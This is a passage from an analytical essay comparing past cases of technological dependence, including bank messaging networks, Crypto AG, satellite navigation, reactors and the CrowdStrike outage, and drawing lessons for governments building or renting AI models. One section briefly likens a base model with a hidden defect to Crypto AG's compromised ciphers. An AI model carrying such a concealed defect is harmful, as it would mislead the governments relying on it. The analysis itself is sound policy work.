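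According to Farrell and Newman, a state near the hub of a network also needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit its position. Internet traffic passes largely through American companies and cables, which allowed American intelligence to gather information on a huge scale. But successive American governments had committed to an open internet and lacked the powers to make companies exclude foreigners from it. Domestic law and policy thus limited what the United States could do abroad, even where no foreign rival could limit it.

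Russia created its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, after Western politicians discussed cutting it off from SWIFT over Ukraine. SPFS was a poor substitute at first because it worked only during office hours on weekdays and limited messages to 20 kilobytes, while SWIFT, according to Fortune (2022), allowed up to 10 megabytes. Russia's central bank cut SPFS charges to about half of SWIFT's, and by 2021 the system carried 20% of domestic transfers but had few foreign members, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported. China launched CIPS, which clears and settles payments in yuan, in 2015.

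Western governments began removing Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022, and by September 2025 they had excluded 27. Russia's domestic payments continued. Its foreign trade also adapted, more by changing currencies than by using SPFS, Russia's own financial messaging system. According to the Bank of Russia, customers paid for about 85% of Russian exports in the currencies of "unfriendly" countries in 2021 and 19% in 2024. Asia Times describes SPFS as a buffer, not an equivalent of SWIFT.

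The number of participants explains much of the difference. SPFS had 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 in 2024, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). A network of n members can connect n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 60 million for SWIFT's 11,000 institutions and about 164,000 for SPFS, or 0.3% as many. A bank with customers worldwide therefore gains little from joining SPFS.

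CIPS is growing faster. It had 1,791 participants by the end of March 2026 and processed an average of 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) a day that month, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). Some observers linked the March peak to the war in Iran and new American threats of sanctions. But many CIPS payments still rely on SWIFT for messaging. Global Finance cites an estimate of 80% and says banks use SWIFT for convenience.

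Exclusion from SWIFT may also be a weaker sanction than its reputation suggests. Good Authority notes that a disconnected bank can still use other channels unless sanctions also forbid the payment itself. Russia's experience supports this. The share of Russian companies reporting trouble with international payments rose from 12% in 2022 to 52% by 2024. In between, the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that dealt with sanctioned Russians. A new messaging system could not solve this problem, because the foreign banks were afraid to accept the money.

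### Why states copy one another without pressure

Security explains why Russia wanted GLONASS, but it is a less convincing reason for a small country with no obvious enemy to start a national AI project. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, offers another explanation. It describes three ways that organisations in the same field become so similar. An organisation may face pressure from others it depends on, such as a lender that attaches conditions. It may imitate organisations that look successful when it doesn't know what to do. Or its staff may have the same education and professional standards as everyone else's, so they independently recommend the same thing.

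John Meyer and colleagues applied a similar idea to states in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They imagined the discovery of an unknown island society and argued that it would soon have a constitution, ministries, a school system and official statistics, whether or not these suited its circumstances. International organisations and experts spread a shared model of what a proper state has, and governments adopt it to be taken seriously. They often adopt it only superficially. A country may write an ambitious education plan without having the teachers to carry it out.

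Martha Finnemore found in a 1993 study that dozens of states, including some with hardly any scientists, set up government bodies for science policy within about two decades, after UNESCO began promoting them. If states had created these bodies to meet practical needs, they should have appeared first in countries with a lot of research to coordinate.

Waltz also expected states to copy one another, but because he thought those that failed to adopt the leader's methods would lose out to their competitors. His theory implies that a national AI system should add to a state's strength, while the theory of Meyer and colleagues implies that a government may be satisfied with having announced one.

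Imitation could increase the number of national AI systems while making them more alike. A ministry that is unsure which base model to adapt may choose the one its neighbours chose, and its engineers may use the same public datasets and aim for the same test scores as engineers elsewhere. This can happen without pressure from any supplier. However, copying can also be a sensible way to avoid other people's mistakes, and the behaviour would look the same in either case. A better test would be whether governments keep paying for their models after the publicity has passed.

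### The five cases compared

| Case | Who had control | What buyers knew | Failure or use against them | Alternatives | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The CIA and, until the early 1990s, the BND | That the company was Swiss, but not who owned it | The owners read their messages for decades | The Soviet Union and China used their own ciphers | Unknown; most buyers never saw a need to switch |
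| Light-water reactors | American reactor makers and, at first, American suppliers of enriched uranium | Who supplied the design and fuel | India lost its fuel supply; a shared fault shut French reactors | Canada, Britain and India kept or developed other designs | 18 years to first power at Dungeness B; about eight years between India's first two Rajasthan reactors |
| CrowdStrike | An American company that could update customers' machines | That they used it, but probably not how its updates spread | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers | Other security software and operating systems, including Chinese products | Already on the market; about ten days for repairs |
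| Satellite navigation | The American armed forces | That the United States could degrade the signal | Poorer civilian accuracy until 2000 | Russia, the EU and China | About €10 billion and 14 years for Galileo; 26 years for BeiDou |
| Bank messaging | A Belgian cooperative under European law and American pressure | That it was a private network; its secret data sharing emerged in 2006 | Surveillance, and the exclusion of Iranian and Russian banks | Russia and China | Systems within a year or so of the 2014 threat, but still far smaller than SWIFT |

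Governments acted on dangers they could see. The limits on GPS were public, and politicians discussed removing Russian banks from SWIFT eight years before it happened, so the states concerned had time to prepare. Crypto AG's customers did not know of the danger, and CrowdStrike's customers knew of it only in general terms. The public cut-off of two American AI models in June 2026 may therefore lead to more new projects than a hidden flaw in a popular base model would, even if the flaw is more dangerous.

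The alternatives mainly protected the states that built them. BeiDou makes China harder to coerce, and SPFS let Russian banks keep exchanging financial messages, but neither stopped the United States from imposing sanctions on other countries. Galileo helps outsiders most because its signals are free to everyone. A national AI system would be more like Galileo if its owner published the weights or shared the system's warnings with other governments.

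### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The Crypto AG affair is a close parallel to a model with a hidden defect, since ordinary use would probably not reveal the defect. However, Crypto's owners could exploit the weakness only because they could intercept the coded messages. A ministry that runs downloaded weights on an isolated machine sends nothing back to the developer, so a hidden defect would have to do its damage through bad answers or faulty code, which the developer could less easily take advantage of.

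Renting a model is riskier in this respect. The government's questions pass through the supplier's servers, and questions about a border dispute or a trade negotiation can reveal what it is planning. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the supplier is a hub, and the state with authority over it could use both effects, monitoring users and cutting them off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Domestic limits kept the United States from closing off the internet, but they are less reassuring now that it has used export controls against foreign users of an AI model.

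Updates matter as much for AI as they did in July 2024. The company behind a rented model can change it for every customer on the same day, so a mistake would reach all of them. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Governments that use the same open model could reduce the danger further by adopting new versions at different times, so that one finds a fault before the rest have switched.

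Network effects are much weaker in AI than in banking, so a country with its own model can start to benefit from it at once. SPFS is of little use to a bank whose partners have not joined, but a model that translates court documents works just as well even if no other country uses it. Customers can also switch models more easily than payment networks. An internal Google memo from 2023, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, described leading AI developers as having "no moat", meaning no lasting protection against competitors.

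The lock-in that favoured light-water reactors is more likely to recur with AI models. Each project that adapts a popular base model adds tools, instructions and trained engineers that make the model easier for the next government to use. A technically better but less familiar model may never catch up. Still, governments would find it easier to reverse a poor choice of model, because they can replace one in months, while a reactor commits its owner for decades.

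Satellite navigation is the most encouraging of these cases and perhaps the least like AI. GPS, which Galileo and BeiDou had to match, improved slowly, and a system that could locate a car to within a few metres was good enough for most users even if GPS was slightly better. Frontier AI changes much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that found the cost of leading models growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If that continued for five years, a budget that could pay for a leading model at the start would cover between a thirty-second and about a five-hundredth of the cost of one at the end. A state that took as long as Europe did with Galileo would be trying to match a very different technology from the one it had set out to copy.

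Receivers can also combine signals from different satellite constellations automatically, because each constellation provides data for calculating the same thing, the receiver's position, and a wrong position stands out when the others agree. AI systems can cross-check one another this way only on questions with one clear answer.

These cases are a biased sample. People remember Crypto AG and CrowdStrike because something went badly wrong, but they rarely discuss the many technologies that states share without harm, such as standard shipping containers, so sharing looks more dangerous than it usually is. Secrecy, however, makes sharing look safer. If the Crypto AG files had not reached journalists, the company might still be considered a neutral supplier that served its customers well, and similar operations may remain undiscovered.

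Successful alternatives like BeiDou are also better documented than projects that ministries abandoned at the planning stage, like Britain's satellites. Averages from the well-known cases therefore probably understate costs and delays. A fairer study would list the technologies that many states imported in a given year, follow all of them for several decades, and count how many caused serious harm. It would also need examples from outside the American sphere, because the United States or an American company was involved in all five of these cases. They are poor evidence of how China would treat countries that came to depend on its models.
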